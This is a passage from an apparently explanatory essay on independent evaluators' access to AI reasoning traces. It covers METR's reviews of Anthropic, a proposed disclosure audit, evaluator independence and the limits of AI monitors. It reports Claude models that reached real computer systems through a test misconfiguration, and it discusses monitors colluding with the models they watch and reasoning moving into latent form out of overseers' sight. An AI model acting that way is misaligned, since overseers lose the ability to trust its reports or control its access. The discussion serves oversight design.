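Three weeks later, METR published its first big report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much they are missing but can't check the reasoning.

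Access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Davies and Bearman's proposal

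Davies and Bearman want access to depend less on each developer's goodwill. They propose that developers let qualified outsiders obtain raw, unsummarised traces through an API, under clear terms. These outsiders could be evaluators working inside the company, independent verification bodies, governments or accredited researchers. They would also receive the relevant details of the model's basic design, in a form they can check themselves.

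This access is the first of five indicators that Davies and Bearman want developers to report, one for each condition that trace monitoring depends on. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none reports all five, but that each indicator has been reported by at least one developer. They infer that reporting all five is feasible.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the companies earned only a "partial" mark on every indicator except the one for the benefit of reading traces as well as actions. A developer could typically earn a partial mark by testing a single kind of task, publishing a result in a research paper instead of with the model, or providing summaries instead of raw data.

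The audit also relied on what the companies had published. Davies and Bearman recommend that embedded evaluators or an independent body repeat it with deeper access.

### Leaks and accidents

Every shared copy gives attackers another place to look. METR (2026) describes precautions that include giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers evaluating that model see its output. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

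Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by working on the developer's own machines. They also usually need far fewer traces than a distiller does, so a leak of their copies might embarrass the developer but would probably do little to help a rival train a model.

Outside testing can go wrong in other ways. In 2026, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the internet during security tests, and they got into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the incidents happened in other organisations' test environments. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices.

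### Who chooses the evaluators

A developer that picks its own evaluators may prefer lenient ones, and evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate those incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information. But the first agreement lasts only eight weeks, and extending it requires Anthropic's consent.

METR is partly protected from this pressure because it is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's own arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to judge. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion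 in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want the technology to look safe.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. But the current system gives evaluators less independence, because a regulator sends the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has the final say on redactions.

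Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest that a separate body supervise the auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026.

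### Sensitive designs

Details of a model's design are especially awkward to share because an evaluator will still remember them after returning a laptop, and a rival might learn what to try from a single sentence. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share such details when they are "highly relevant" to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of accidental leaks.

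Davies and Bearman still consider the details essential, because a model may keep writing traces after it no longer needs them for difficult reasoning. Someone who saw only the traces could be falsely reassured.

METR's pilot suggests a compromise. The companies gave METR information about their designs. METR kept the designs private but reported that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a chain of thought. This gave the public the fact that mattered for monitoring while revealing little that rivals could copy.

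### AI overseers with a key

A company with millions of traces to check needs AI to read most of them, so an AI monitor will often hold the key. An attacker who took over the monitor could read everything it reads. The monitor could also fail without an attack. Davies and Bearman note that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model is not trying to deceive it, and that a monitor might collude with the model it is watching.

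Restricting the monitor's output limits how much of the secret it can leak. If it can answer only yes or no about each of 1,000 traces, it can reveal at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. A written explanation would be more useful to an investigator but could reveal more of the secret. Restricting output doesn't stop a compromised monitor from clearing a dangerous trace. To catch that, people could plant known examples of misconduct among the traces and have a model from a different developer recheck a sample.

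### When no readable copy exists

All these arrangements work only if somebody has a readable version to share. A software vendor usually does, although it may have bought some components only in compiled form. An AI developer has no source code for its model's weights, and no text to hand over when the model uses latent reasoning.

Davies and Bearman expect that if a developer moved completely to latent reasoning, the first outward sign would be that readable traces disappeared from the APIs that approved outsiders use. A partial move would be harder to spot because the APIs would still return traces. The developer could give overseers the model's activations instead of readable traces, but the tools for interpreting activations are still unreliable.

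METR's reassuring conclusion about step-by-step reasoning applies to the models it examined in early 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which can do more without written reasoning. Evaluators would need to examine each new design to know whether its reasoning traces still contain what they want to check.
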